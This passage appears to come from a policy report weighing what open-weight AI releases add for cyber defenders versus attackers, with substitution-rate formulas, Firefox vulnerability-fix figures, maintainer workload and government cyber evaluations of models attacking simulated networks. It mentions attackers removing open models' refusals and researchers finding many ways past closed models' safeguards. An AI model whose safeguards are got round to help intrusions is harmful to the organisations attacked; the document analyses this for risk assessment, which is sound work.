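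The test leaves out most of the routine defensive work that Blue is meant for, so these figures do not show that Blue is useless. They do show that a baseline needs more detail than "has vetted access". A hospital with Blue access may have a good substitute for the open model when analysing a suspicious file, but none when testing whether an intruder could chain two flaws together. Blue users also get reduced refusals only on some models. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users, and only Red users can have them relaxed.

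GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, is more restricted still. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws within limits that researchers set. Even an organisation with Red access needs separate approval to use it. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that OpenAI limited it to a small number of customers because of concern that malicious users could supercharge cyberattacks with it.

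### Defenders whom the programmes leave out

According to an October version of its programme page, Anthropic may refuse an applicant if it cannot confirm who the applicant is or judges that the applicant's main business is not defensive. It also considers whether a country's laws could force the applicant to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A legitimate security firm could therefore be refused because of its country's laws, which it cannot change.

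Other defenders will not apply because of the conditions on data retention. Anthropic normally requires customers in the programme to let it retain their data to monitor for misuse, though some are exempt. OpenAI does not guarantee zero data retention under Daybreak. Either condition may be unacceptable to a hospital whose logs contain patient records, so there is a strong case for crediting an open-weight release with this group's defensive uses.

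Small organisations often have no security staff to apply for access. They depend on outside firms, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets a firm simply extend its access to its clients. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service. By December it was accepting applications for services in which the firm's staff use the model and hand over finished work, and for some defensive products, but not for products that let customers instruct the model directly. OpenAI runs a partner programme that lets approved security companies build its models into what they sell. A clinic might therefore get help from Mythos or GPT-5.6 without having an account, so the reviewer should ask the clinic's suppliers whether they use these models before counting it as excluded.

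Vetted access can also disappear. In June the US government issued an export-control directive suspending all access to Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company later restored access for a set of US organisations with government approval. A hospital abroad that had built its defences around Mythos 5 would have lost access, with no say in the decision. A downloaded open-weight model can't be withdrawn this way, so it has some value as insurance even to organisations that currently have something better.

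### A formula for what a release adds

Commey uses a simple mathematical model of these differences. If a developer withholds its weights, each group waits an unknown time for an adequate substitute. Commey assumes that the chance of getting one stays constant from month to month. The rate λ (lambda) measures how fast substitutes arrive. The average wait is 1 ÷ λ years, so a rate of 0.5 means an average wait of two years.

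With a constant rate, the probability that the group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. A release helps the group only in that case, since otherwise it would have had the capability anyway. If q is how useful the capability is to the group, then:

expected capability added by the release at time t = q × e^(−λt)

Commey gives illustrative values for two of the groups. For sophisticated attackers, q is 1.10 and λ is 0.95, which means an average wait of about 13 months. For defenders, q is 0.95 and λ is 0.70, an average of about 17 months. After one year, the results are:

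- sophisticated attackers: 1.10 × e^(−0.95) = 1.10 × 0.387 ≈ 0.43
- defenders: 0.95 × e^(−0.70) = 0.95 × 0.497 ≈ 0.47.

Defenders gain slightly more, even though the capability is less useful to them, because they would have waited longer for a substitute. Commey proves that this always happens when the capability is equally useful to both groups and attackers find substitutes faster. When usefulness differs, the answer can depend on the date the reviewer picks. The same inputs give these results at other dates:

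| Time after the decision | Added for sophisticated attackers | Added for defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| 6 months | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 1 year | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 2 years | 0.16 | 0.23 |

The lines for attackers and defenders cross about seven months after release. A reviewer who considers the first six months would find that attackers gain more, while one who looks a year ahead would find that defenders do, even if both agree on the facts. The assessment should therefore state which date it uses, and preferably show results for several.

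A figure for one date also ignores how long each group has had the capability. Commey therefore adds up the time each group would have a substitute if the developer withheld the model, giving later years less weight. At the paper's discount rate of 0.35, access a year from now counts about 70 per cent as much as access today. Sophisticated attackers would then have the equivalent of 2.09 years of access and defenders 1.90, compared with 2.86 for a group that had the model from the start. Under the model's assumptions, withholding gives attackers more of this time than defenders whenever attackers have the higher λ.

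This comparison of waiting times mostly leaves out opportunistic attackers, because Commey expects them to have very few substitutes. If their λ is close to zero, e^(−λt) stays close to 1 and a release gives them nearly all of q at any date. Commey gives no value for their q, but even a small one could cancel defenders' lead over sophisticated attackers, which is less than 0.05 after one year. A q of 0.05 would be enough if a unit of capability did as much harm in an attacker's hands as it prevented in a defender's.

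The same increase in capability will not have the same value to everyone. The three results measure added ability, so a reviewer still has to estimate how much harm or protection each group would produce with it. An increase of 0.47 for defenders and 0.43 for attackers is not evidence that a release would reduce harm.

### How extra routes change the result

The formula can show how one change in the baseline affects the rest. When a group has several independent routes to a substitute, Commey adds their rates. Suppose, as an invented example, that the attackers' rate of 0.95 consists of 0.20 from theft, 0.30 from distillation and 0.45 from rival releases. If AI companies made theft impossible, the total would fall to 0.75, and a release would add 0.52 after a year instead of 0.43. Better security at closed laboratories makes an open release more valuable to sophisticated attackers because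 they have fewer other ways to get the capability.

Vetted access has the opposite effect on defenders. Suppose a provider immediately gives half of them, weighted by how much they protect, access to an equally good hosted model. A release then adds nothing for that half. If the other half still has Commey's rate of 0.70, the average gain across all defenders drops from 0.47 to about 0.24, well below the attackers' 0.43. A single average λ would hide who gains, so the reviewer should do a separate calculation for the excluded defenders and then ask how much harm they could prevent.

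Commey includes a counterexample in which a release helps attackers far more than defenders. The capability is equally useful to both groups (q = 1), but attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 per year, an average wait of five years, while defenders find them at 1.5 per year, an average wait of eight months. After one year, the release adds e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82 for attackers and e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.22 for defenders, so attackers gain about 3.7 times as much. Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to create roughly this difference in access by admitting defenders quickly to their strongest models and keeping everyone else out. If they succeed, another company's decision to publish an equally strong model deserves little credit for helping defenders.

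A release can add more for attackers than for defenders even when attackers would find substitutes faster. In another of Commey's examples, attackers' λ is 2 and defenders' is 0.5, but the capability is five times as useful to attackers, so the release adds about 0.68 for attackers and 0.61 for defenders.

A state agency may already have an adequate substitute for the model. If so, a release adds nothing to the agency's abilities, and withholding the model would keep it only from defenders and opportunistic attackers. A reviewer should want evidence that the agency's tool does the same task before making this assumption, because the assumption removes the most capable attackers from the risk estimate.

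### What nobody has measured

Commey presents the rates as illustrations, and no one has measured them for any group. According to the paper, it has also not been measured how long sophisticated attackers need to find an adequate substitute, or how long it takes and how much it costs different defenders to obtain one they can legally use. Nor is it known how many attackers could act only because of a public release. Researchers do track how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, but the lag between release dates doesn't show how long a particular hospital or criminal group takes to get a working tool.

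The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, because it means that a substitute is as likely to arrive in the first month as in the twelfth. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, which implies a low chance at first and a high one later. If that forecast were exact, withholding a similar model would keep the capability scarce for half a year and achieve almost nothing after a year. A constant rate would therefore understate the effect of withholding early on and overstate it later.

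Commey also treats the groups' waiting times as independent, but one company can end the wait for everyone by publishing a strong model, as DeepSeek did for reasoning models when it released R1 in January 2025. The formula for each group's gain still works then if the rate is right, but a reviewer can no longer assume that attackers and defenders will get their substitutes at different times.

Two further simplifications affect small organisations and opportunistic attackers most. The basic version of the model treats everyone as able to use a published AI model immediately, although many lack the hardware or skill. It also treats a substitute as either adequate or worthless, but real attackers can already download older models that do part of the job. A λ near zero is therefore plausible for them only if the task needs the newest capability. When an older model can do most of the task, the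 reviewer should reduce q to the improvement from the new one.

The defenders' rates would be the easiest to start measuring. Anthropic and OpenAI know how many organisations apply to their programmes, how long each waits and how many they refuse. If they published those figures by country and type of organisation, reviewers could estimate λ from observed waiting times, instead of assuming it, for at least some defenders. Thieves and resellers keep no public records, so the attackers' rates will probably remain a range of guesses. A reviewer can still try the low and high ends of that range and report whether this changes which group gains most.

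## How vulnerability discovery becomes protection

A hospital can download a capable open-weight model and use it to search its software for flaws, but nobody is safer until someone confirms a flaw, writes a fix and installs it on the computers that need it. Companies usually announce how many flaws their AI has found. To count the defensive benefit, a reviewer has to estimate how many of those flaws are fixed on the affected computers, and how many of the fixed flaws an attacker would otherwise have used.

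### From a report to a fix

A search for flaws first produces candidate reports, each a claim that some piece of code is insecure. Many of these claims are wrong. For example, code that looks dangerous may be harmless because another part of the program checks its input first.

The most convincing way to confirm a candidate vulnerability is a test case, an input that makes the program visibly misbehave. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a system that uses an AI model to produce test cases for the Firefox browser. The system gives the model one source file, tells it that the file contains a bug, and asks it to find the bug and build a test case. The system then runs the test to filter out claims that can't be reproduced. One test exposed a bug that fuzzers had missed for years by adding more than 65,535 rows to a table on a web page, which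 overflowed a field too small to hold that number.

A confirmed flaw may still be of little use to an attacker. Firefox runs each website inside a sandbox, a restricted process that limits the damage from a break-in, so an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to take over the browser. Firefox's engineers generally don't produce a proof of impact, which demonstrates what an attacker could do. They assume that certain kinds of crash could be exploitable with enough effort, and use the time saved to find and fix more bugs. A smaller team may need the proof to decide what to fix first.

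After a vulnerability is found, an engineer writes a fix, a colleague reviews it, and someone tests that it does not break anything else. The software's maker includes the fix in a release, and users install it, sometimes long afterwards. A hospital that finds a flaw in software it bought can rarely fix the flaw itself, so it usually has to report it to the vendor and wait.

### What an accepted fix costs

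Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics*, divide the cost of a search into five parts:

total cost = generation + validation + impact assessment + packaging + triage

Generation is what the searcher pays for the model and the computers used with it. Validation means reproducing candidate vulnerabilities and removing duplicates. Impact assessment means demonstrating a vulnerability's impact when someone needs proof. Packaging means preparing a patch, tests and an explanation for the software's maintainers, the people who look after its code. Triage is the maintainers' work of ranking the reports, reviewing the patches and shipping them.

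The cost of one accepted result is then:

cost per accepted result = (generation + validation + packaging + triage) ÷ (candidates × share confirmed)

The formula counts every confirmed flaw as a success. If maintainers fix only some of them, a reviewer should divide by the number of fixes instead, which gives a higher figure.

A hypothetical comparison shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose a hosted model and a cheaper open-weight model each find 50 real flaws, but the open-weight model raises far more false alarms. Staff time costs $150 an hour, checking each reported flaw takes one hour, and fixing each real flaw and releasing the fix takes ten hours.

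| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 250 | 1,000 |
| Share confirmed | 20% | 5% |
| Generation | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Validation | $37,500 | $150,000 |
| Packaging and triage | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| Cost per candidate generated | $40 | $1 |
| Cost per fix | $2,450 | $4,520 |

The open-weight model costs one-fortieth as much per candidate but nearly twice as much per fix. Pesoli and colleagues still expect open-weight models to lower the total cost in some roles, such as a first filter in a system that automatically tests each suspected vulnerability. They recommend comparing models by the cost of the whole process at a given quality.

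The published figures for real searches cover only parts of this sum. Anthropic reported that a search with Mythos Preview took about 1,000 runs, cost under $20,000 and found several dozen flaws. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, the average cost per finding was at most $417 to $833, before any review outside Anthropic. Anthropic also said that the run that found the search's best-known flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

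In an earlier search of Firefox, Anthropic submitted 112 reports, of which 22 turned out to be vulnerabilities. The other 90 may have included ordinary bugs worth fixing. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that checking the reports cost $5,600 to $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability, assuming each report took between half an hour and two hours at $100 to $250 an hour. They assumed the hours and wages because neither company published its own figures. Still, the estimate makes it plausible that people's time costs at least as much as the model.

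The number of reports is a poor measure of protection because anyone can increase it by reporting weaker suspicions, which maintainers then have to check. For open-source software, Pesoli and colleagues would rather count accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time. A developer who wants credit for its model's defensive uses should be able to state how many candidate vulnerabilities the model produced and how many of those maintainers received, accepted and fixed.

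### The Firefox results

Firefox is the best-documented case of AI search leading to shipped fixes. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scanned nearly 6,000 Firefox code files over two weeks and found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. Mozilla fixed them in Firefox 148, according to a statement in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Mozilla then tried an early version of Mythos Preview, and Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 more vulnerabilities. Of those, 180 were high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

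Over the whole of April 2026, Mozilla shipped fixes for 423 security bugs. The monthly figure for 2025 had been between 20 and 30. The 423 came from several sources:

| How the bug came to light | Bugs fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models | about 37 |
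| Fuzzing and other methods | about 37 |

(Mozilla gives the last three as a rough three-way split of 111 bugs.)

These 423 fixes are in a released product, so they are much stronger evidence than a count of candidates. They can't be counted as 423 prevented attacks, because most of the bugs would have been useless to an attacker on their own, and nobody knows how many an attacker would have found. The fixes also took an unusual amount of work, with more than 100 people contributing code. The team already had a large fuzzing system to build on, and it connected the AI search to its tools for removing duplicates, tracking bugs and managing releases. Mozilla notes that other projects may be able to reuse the search software, but each needs its own version of the rest.

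Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are closed models, so a reviewer must count the fixes they led to as part of the baseline rather than as a benefit of an open release. To claim similar benefits for open weights, a developer needs evidence that its model finds real flaws about as reliably as these two do and that its users get those flaws fixed.

There is some evidence for the first part. CAISI, the US government centre that succeeded the AI Safety Institute, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the open-weight model's cyber abilities were at about the level of Opus 4.6, the model behind the first 22 Firefox fixes. But CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on hacking puzzles and writing exploits, not on whether it helps anyone repair software. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June, when Firefox's engineers had already moved on to a stronger model. A release like this probably adds most for projects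 that had no access to Mythos.

### What open-weight models have achieved

Some open-weight models are cheap enough for almost any defender to use. In July 2026 the network equipment company Cisco published two small models, Antares-350M and Antares-1B, which search code for a type of flaw the user names, such as one that lets an outsider run commands on the machine. The model explores the files with up to 15 commands and lists the ones that may contain the flaw.

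Cisco scored the models on 500 tasks using F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that combines precision (the share of listed files that contain the flaw) and recall (the share of flawed files that the model lists). The model card, fdtn-ai's *antares-350m*, gives 0.209 for Antares-1B and 0.135 for the smaller model. GLM-5.2 scored 0.186, and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 scored 0.229 at its highest effort. A larger Antares-3B reached 0.223, but Cisco did not publish it with the other two. Help Net Security's *Cisco’s open-weight Antares models make vulnerability localization cheaper* (2026) puts the cost of one run of the test at about $141 for GPT-5.5 and $12.50 for GLM-5.2. Antares was about 172 times cheaper than GPT-5.5, or roughly 80 cents per run.

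The low price helps a small team, but all of these scores are low. On average, only about a quarter of the files that Antares-1B listed contained the flaw. Every task had a flaw to find, so the scores don't measure how often the models would flag sound code by mistake. *Antares* (2026), Cisco's technical report, acknowledges weak results on large codebases and on flaws spread across several places. The models only name files, so somebody still has to read the file, find the flaw, confirm it and fix it.

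Cisco tries to keep the models away from criminals by vetting the people who ask to download them, according to Axios' *Cisco open-sources AI models for bug hunting* (2026). But the licence lets anyone who receives a copy pass it on.

Larger open-weight models do better. In an independent test, *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), the security company Semgrep compared several with closed models on one common flaw, in which a website fails to check whether a user may see the record they ask for. For example, a patient might change a number in a hospital website's address and read somebody else's file. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored an F1 of 39 per cent, at about $0.17 per flaw found. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, scored 37 or 28 per cent depending on which Claude model it ran. The other open-weight models scored between 17 and 23 per cent.

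Semgrep's own product, which steers closed models towards the relevant code, scored up to 61 per cent. Semgrep therefore had a commercial reason to conclude that the surrounding software matters more than the model, although Mozilla's experience supports the same view. The company warned that this was one task, one dataset and one run. Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the test five times on its most difficult codebase, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 each found only 14 per cent of 27 known flaws per scan on average.

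Newer open-weight models have kept up with the previous generation of closed ones. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* reports that GLM-5.3 cost about one-seventh as much as Opus 4.8, though the best closed models still did better. On Vercel's *DeepsecBench*, another test of finding flaws, the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 17.56 and the closed GPT-5.6 Sol scored 35.58.

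The gap between open and closed models narrows when someone tells the model where to look. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) gave ten inexpensive models the files containing 95 published flaws that the researchers' company, AISLE, had found with AI. In four attempts, the best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, found 62 of the 95. The best closed model tested found 65, though the team deliberately left out the strongest closed models. The models did well on web applications and much worse on programs in C, the language of much basic internet software, where a typical model found 31 per cent of the flaws.

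Those results overstate the models' ability to search for flaws, because choosing the right file is a large part of the job. The flaws were also public, so the models' training data may have included them. In a smaller experiment, *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave models the files containing six flaws linked to Mythos. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and the open-weight Kimi K2 found none.

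Outside benchmarks, people have used open-weight models to find previously unreported flaws. The security company F5 mentions 19 that Kimi K3 found in Redis, a widely used database. Z.ai claims far more for its GLM models. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's public register listed 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects on 18 August. Only 53 had been disclosed, and the rest were still under embargo, the period in which finders keep a flaw secret while the maintainer prepares a fix.

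A reviewer should be careful about crediting Z.ai's findings to open weights. The company announced the total the day it postponed publishing GLM-5.3, so whatever that model had contributed by then came from controlled use. Z.ai also offered to scan maintainers' public code, according to Axios. Maintainers can accept that offer whether or not anyone else can download the model. A count of findings also leaves out how many of them maintainers have accepted and fixed.

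The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by the US military research agency DARPA, came closer to measuring repair. In the final in August 2025, the competing systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software, and patched 43 of them. The finalists released their systems as open source, but the systems relied heavily on hosted models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The contest is therefore evidence for publishing security software, but provides little evidence about publishing model weights. A patch can also pass a contest's tests without a maintainer agreeing to ship it.

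Open-weight models can therefore find real flaws, sometimes as well as closed models that were the best available a few months earlier. But open-weight models have no equivalent of the Firefox figures, in which the people who shipped the accepted fixes counted them. Until a developer produces such figures, a reviewer should treat the share of findings that lead to fixes as an assumption and try both low and high values.

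### Maintainers who cannot keep up

Maintainers have to deal with every report, whichever model produced it. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for several large open-source projects, wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (April 2026) that their processes were "bursting at the seams". A plausible report can force a maintainer to work through unfamiliar code, test several versions of the program and arrange a release. Pesoli and colleagues point out that volunteers often do this at night and at weekends, for companies that depend on their software and contribute little to its upkeep.

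Until recently, the main complaint was about worthless AI-generated reports. Asking a model to find a problem in some code takes almost no effort, but showing that the reported problem does not exist can take a good deal. Mozilla found that the reports improved greatly within a few months in early 2026 because of better models and better systems for testing their claims. Good reports waste less time, but they lead to more fixes, each of which still needs care.

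Anthropic's own search of open-source software ran into this limit. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, counts 23,019 candidates, of which 1,596 had reached maintainers after about 60 days. Anthropic had validated 467 of those and sent the other 1,129 unchecked at the maintainers' request. By Anthropic's count on 22 May, maintainers had patched 97. Many of the reports were recent, so that share should have risen since. But Garrity estimates that getting through all the candidates at the same pace would take more than two years.

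Maintainers can increase the number of vulnerabilities they fix. TechSpot (2026) reports that each release of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, now fixes nearly 2,000 catalogued vulnerabilities, after several years at about 500. But many Linux developers work on the kernel as part of their jobs. The only maintainer of a small library, working unpaid, might not manage even a modest increase.

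An open release may make the queue of vulnerability reports harder to manage. Anthropic could hold back thousands of candidate vulnerabilities and send them out only as fast as maintainers could handle them. Thousands of people running the same open-weight model have no shared queue, so several may report the same flaw or send a maintainer everything the model suggests. Maintainers can also run the model themselves, at their own pace, if they have the equipment. Pesoli and colleagues want organisations that depend on open-source software to check each finding and prepare a tested patch before reporting it. A reviewer could reasonably give more credit for a release that comes with funding for this kind of help. Without it, more reports to an overloaded project may produce no more fixes, or may delay the fix for a more serious flaw.

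### Would an attacker have found the same flaw?

Fixing a flaw prevents an attack only if someone would have exploited it. That depends partly on rediscovery, the chance that someone independently finds a flaw another person has already found. If rediscovery is very rare, most fixes remove flaws that no attacker would have known about. Fixes become more valuable, and delays more dangerous, as rediscovery becomes more common.

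The published estimates of how often flaws are rediscovered predate modern AI and disagree with one another. A RAND Corporation study found that others rediscovered only about 6 per cent of flaws within a year. In July 2017 a Harvard team put the figure at 15 to 20 per cent for Android, Chrome and Firefox, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), the team's revised paper from that October, used more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and found rates of 12.7 per cent overall, 10.8 per cent for Chrome and 21.9 per cent for Android. More than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first disclosure.

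A reviewer needs to know the chance that an attacker finds the flaw before users have the fix, and none of these figures measures that. Researchers can count duplicate reports, but attackers keep the flaws they find secret. Finding a flaw is only a first step towards using it, so an attack is less likely than rediscovery.

AI has almost certainly made rediscovery more common. In the same discussion where Stanley complained about the flood of reports, Jacob Bachmeyer advised treating any flaw found by a language model as already public. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the Linux company Red Hat, agreed, saying that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws while they were still under embargo. Coopersmith (2026) noted there that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several widely used domain-name servers had reached similar conclusions. Garrity found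 cases in Anthropic's ledger where a patch appeared before Anthropic had reported the flaw, possibly because someone else had found it first.

Semgrep's tests help explain why two users of the same model find the same flaws. On the difficult codebase, five models, three of them open-weight, all found the same 4 of the 27 flaws and missed the same 19. They found a missing check on file downloads, which is a textbook example, but missed the same mistake in less familiar places. Together, the five models found only one more flaw than the best of them found alone.

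On average, a GLM-5.2 scan found about 14 per cent of the flaws in that codebase. But across five scans it found six of the flaws at least once, and an average scan found about 63 per cent of those six. So if one GLM user has found a flaw, a second user who scans the code once may have roughly a 60 per cent chance of finding it too. Six flaws in one codebase are too few for a precise estimate, but in the larger test by Simecek and colleagues, a single pass found on average 68 per cent of what the same model found in four.

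Once a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers can run the same search for vulnerabilities as defenders and are likely to find many of the same flaws, so the release increases the need for fixes as well as the number of them.

Suppose attackers would have exploited a particular flaw with a probability of 5 per cent without the release, and 10 per cent now that they have the model. A defender who uses the model to fix the flaw removes the whole 10 per cent. Compared with the baseline, however, the probability has fallen only from 5 per cent to zero. The other 5 points are a danger that the release created and the defender then removed. It would be a mistake to credit the release with all 10 unless the reviewer has also counted those 5 points as added risk. Both methods give the same result if the reviewer applies them consistently:

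- **Counting only the change from the baseline:** 0 − 5 = −5 points.
- **Counting the added risk and the full repair:** +5 − 10 = −5 points.

Some of the fixed flaws were within attackers' reach before any AI release. For example, The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Mozilla had not seen any that an elite human researcher could not have found. State agencies employ such researchers, so fixing those bugs could prevent attacks that would have happened even without a release. Because opportunistic attackers don't have that expertise, most of the danger from them might come from the release itself.

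### From 1,000 candidates to four attacks

The following example combines these stages. The first percentage is close to the rate in Anthropic's early Firefox search, and the rest are invented. For simplicity, it counts each exploited flaw as one attack, although attackers could use a flaw in popular software against thousands of victims.

| Stage | Share that remains | Number left |
|---|---|---|
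| Defenders generate candidates with the released model | – | 1,000 |
| Someone confirms the flaw | 20% | 200 |
| The maintainer fixes it | 60% | 120 |
| Users install the fix in time | 70% | 84 |
| Attackers would otherwise have exploited it | 10% | 8.4 |
| Attackers could have found it without the release | 50% | 4.2 |

One thousand reports thus prevent about four attacks that would have happened without the release. Defenders also stop about four attacks that relied on flaws the attackers could have found only with the released model. Stopping these only returns the risk to its level before the release.

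Even the estimate of about four prevented attacks may be too high. If defenders using hosted models would have fixed a third of these flaws anyway, the release itself prevents only 2.8. And if the maintainers can make at most 120 fixes, doubling the number of candidate flaws to 2,000 still prevents only about four attacks.

The example also leaves 116 of the 200 confirmed flaws open to attack, either because nobody fixed them or because users did not install the fix in time. If attackers with the model exploit 10 per cent of these, there will be 11.6 attacks. Without the release, they would have exploited 5 per cent of all 200 flaws, or 10. The release therefore prevents 4.2 attacks but makes 5.8 new ones possible, a net increase of 1.6.

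Better repair would reverse this. If maintainers fixed 90 per cent of the confirmed flaws instead of 60, and users still installed the fixes at the same rate, 74 flaws would remain open and attackers would exploit 7.4 of them, 2.6 fewer than without the release. With these figures, the release reduces attacks only if defenders protect more than half of the flaws it helps both sides find.

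## What attackers gain in cyber operations from the same models

A criminal can download the same open-weight model that a hospital's security staff use, and use it to attack more organisations, get further into each one, or spend less on each attempt. A reviewer has to measure these gains, called the attacker uplift, in the same way as the protection that defenders gain in order to compare the two.

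### Measuring both sides on the same terms

The reviewer has to compare what attackers and defenders gain from the same model, so the fixes that Mozilla made with Mythos Preview can't offset attacks that criminals carry out with a weaker open-weight model. The reviewer also has to use the same baseline and period for both sides, rather than compare a year of repairs with a month of attacks. If GLM-5.2 is already public, the reviewer should count only what a newer model adds for each side.

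Attackers can remove an open-weight model's refusals, so the reviewer should measure how much the model helps them once the refusals are gone. Some open-weight models rarely refuse in the first place. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the safety organisation SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was given, while the closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the test. For a criminal, a closed model may therefore be a poor substitute for an equally skilled open one. But some closed models are easier to trick, and the research group Far.ai found hundreds of general-purpose ways past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

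The number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeeds, and releasing a model can change both. Suppose criminals try to break into clinics 1,000 times a year. A new model lets them triple their attempts, though a smaller share succeeds because they also try better-protected clinics. Some clinics use the same model to repair their systems.

| Invented example | Attempts | Share that succeed | Successful attacks |
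|---|---|---|---|
| Without the release | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Only attackers use the model | 3,000 | 4% | 120 |
| Both sides use the model | 3,000 | 3% | 90 |

The release enables 70 additional attacks and helps defenders prevent 30, for a net increase of 40. To cancel the attackers' gain, the clinics would have to reduce the attackers' success rate to below 1.7 per cent. A reviewer who looked only at success rates would wrongly conclude that the release had made the clinics safer.

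Laboratory tests mostly give evidence about how likely an attack is to succeed, so a reviewer has to look at real attacks to learn how many are attempted.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first estimate of this gap in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones.

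AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks in fields such as cryptography and reverse engineering, which means working out how a program operates without its source code. The easiest 18 needed a technical background but little security experience. The hardest eight would normally need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.)

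AISI then had the models attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
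| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks and can't tell whether a model that stalled lacked hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan.

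The estimate applies only to the best open-weight model. In the simulated network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models for cyber work. The lag also depends on the test. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 agrees with AISI's result on the short tasks. But *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports a private test of ten break-in scenarios in which GLM 5.1, an earlier model than GLM-5.2, beat Opus 4.6, so there was no lag on that test.

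The open-weight models were much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run in the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker who cares more about reaching many targets than about reaching difficult ones might prefer the weaker model.

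AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. The baseline for the later open release should include whatever they fix in those months.

### Kimi K3 and later models

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 while it was available only as a hosted model, and published the results on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. This is a rare public example of outsiders testing how much a model helps attackers before its open release.

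*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code, and scores how far the model gets towards a working exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

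In the second test, The Last Ones, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best closed models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access.

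Kimi K3 scored eight percentage points higher on ExploitBench than GLM-5.2, which attackers could already download, and got six steps further through the network. Those six steps may matter more than they seem to, because an attacker who stalls at step 11 may gain nothing, while one who completes every step controls the network.

The institutes called the assessment preliminary, and its small samples leave a lot of room for error. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. No successes in 41 is still compatible with a rate of up to about 7 per cent on similar flaws, and an attacker can try many flaws. The institutes also switched off the closed models' external safeguards for the test, so the results for those models show more than an ordinary customer could get them to do.

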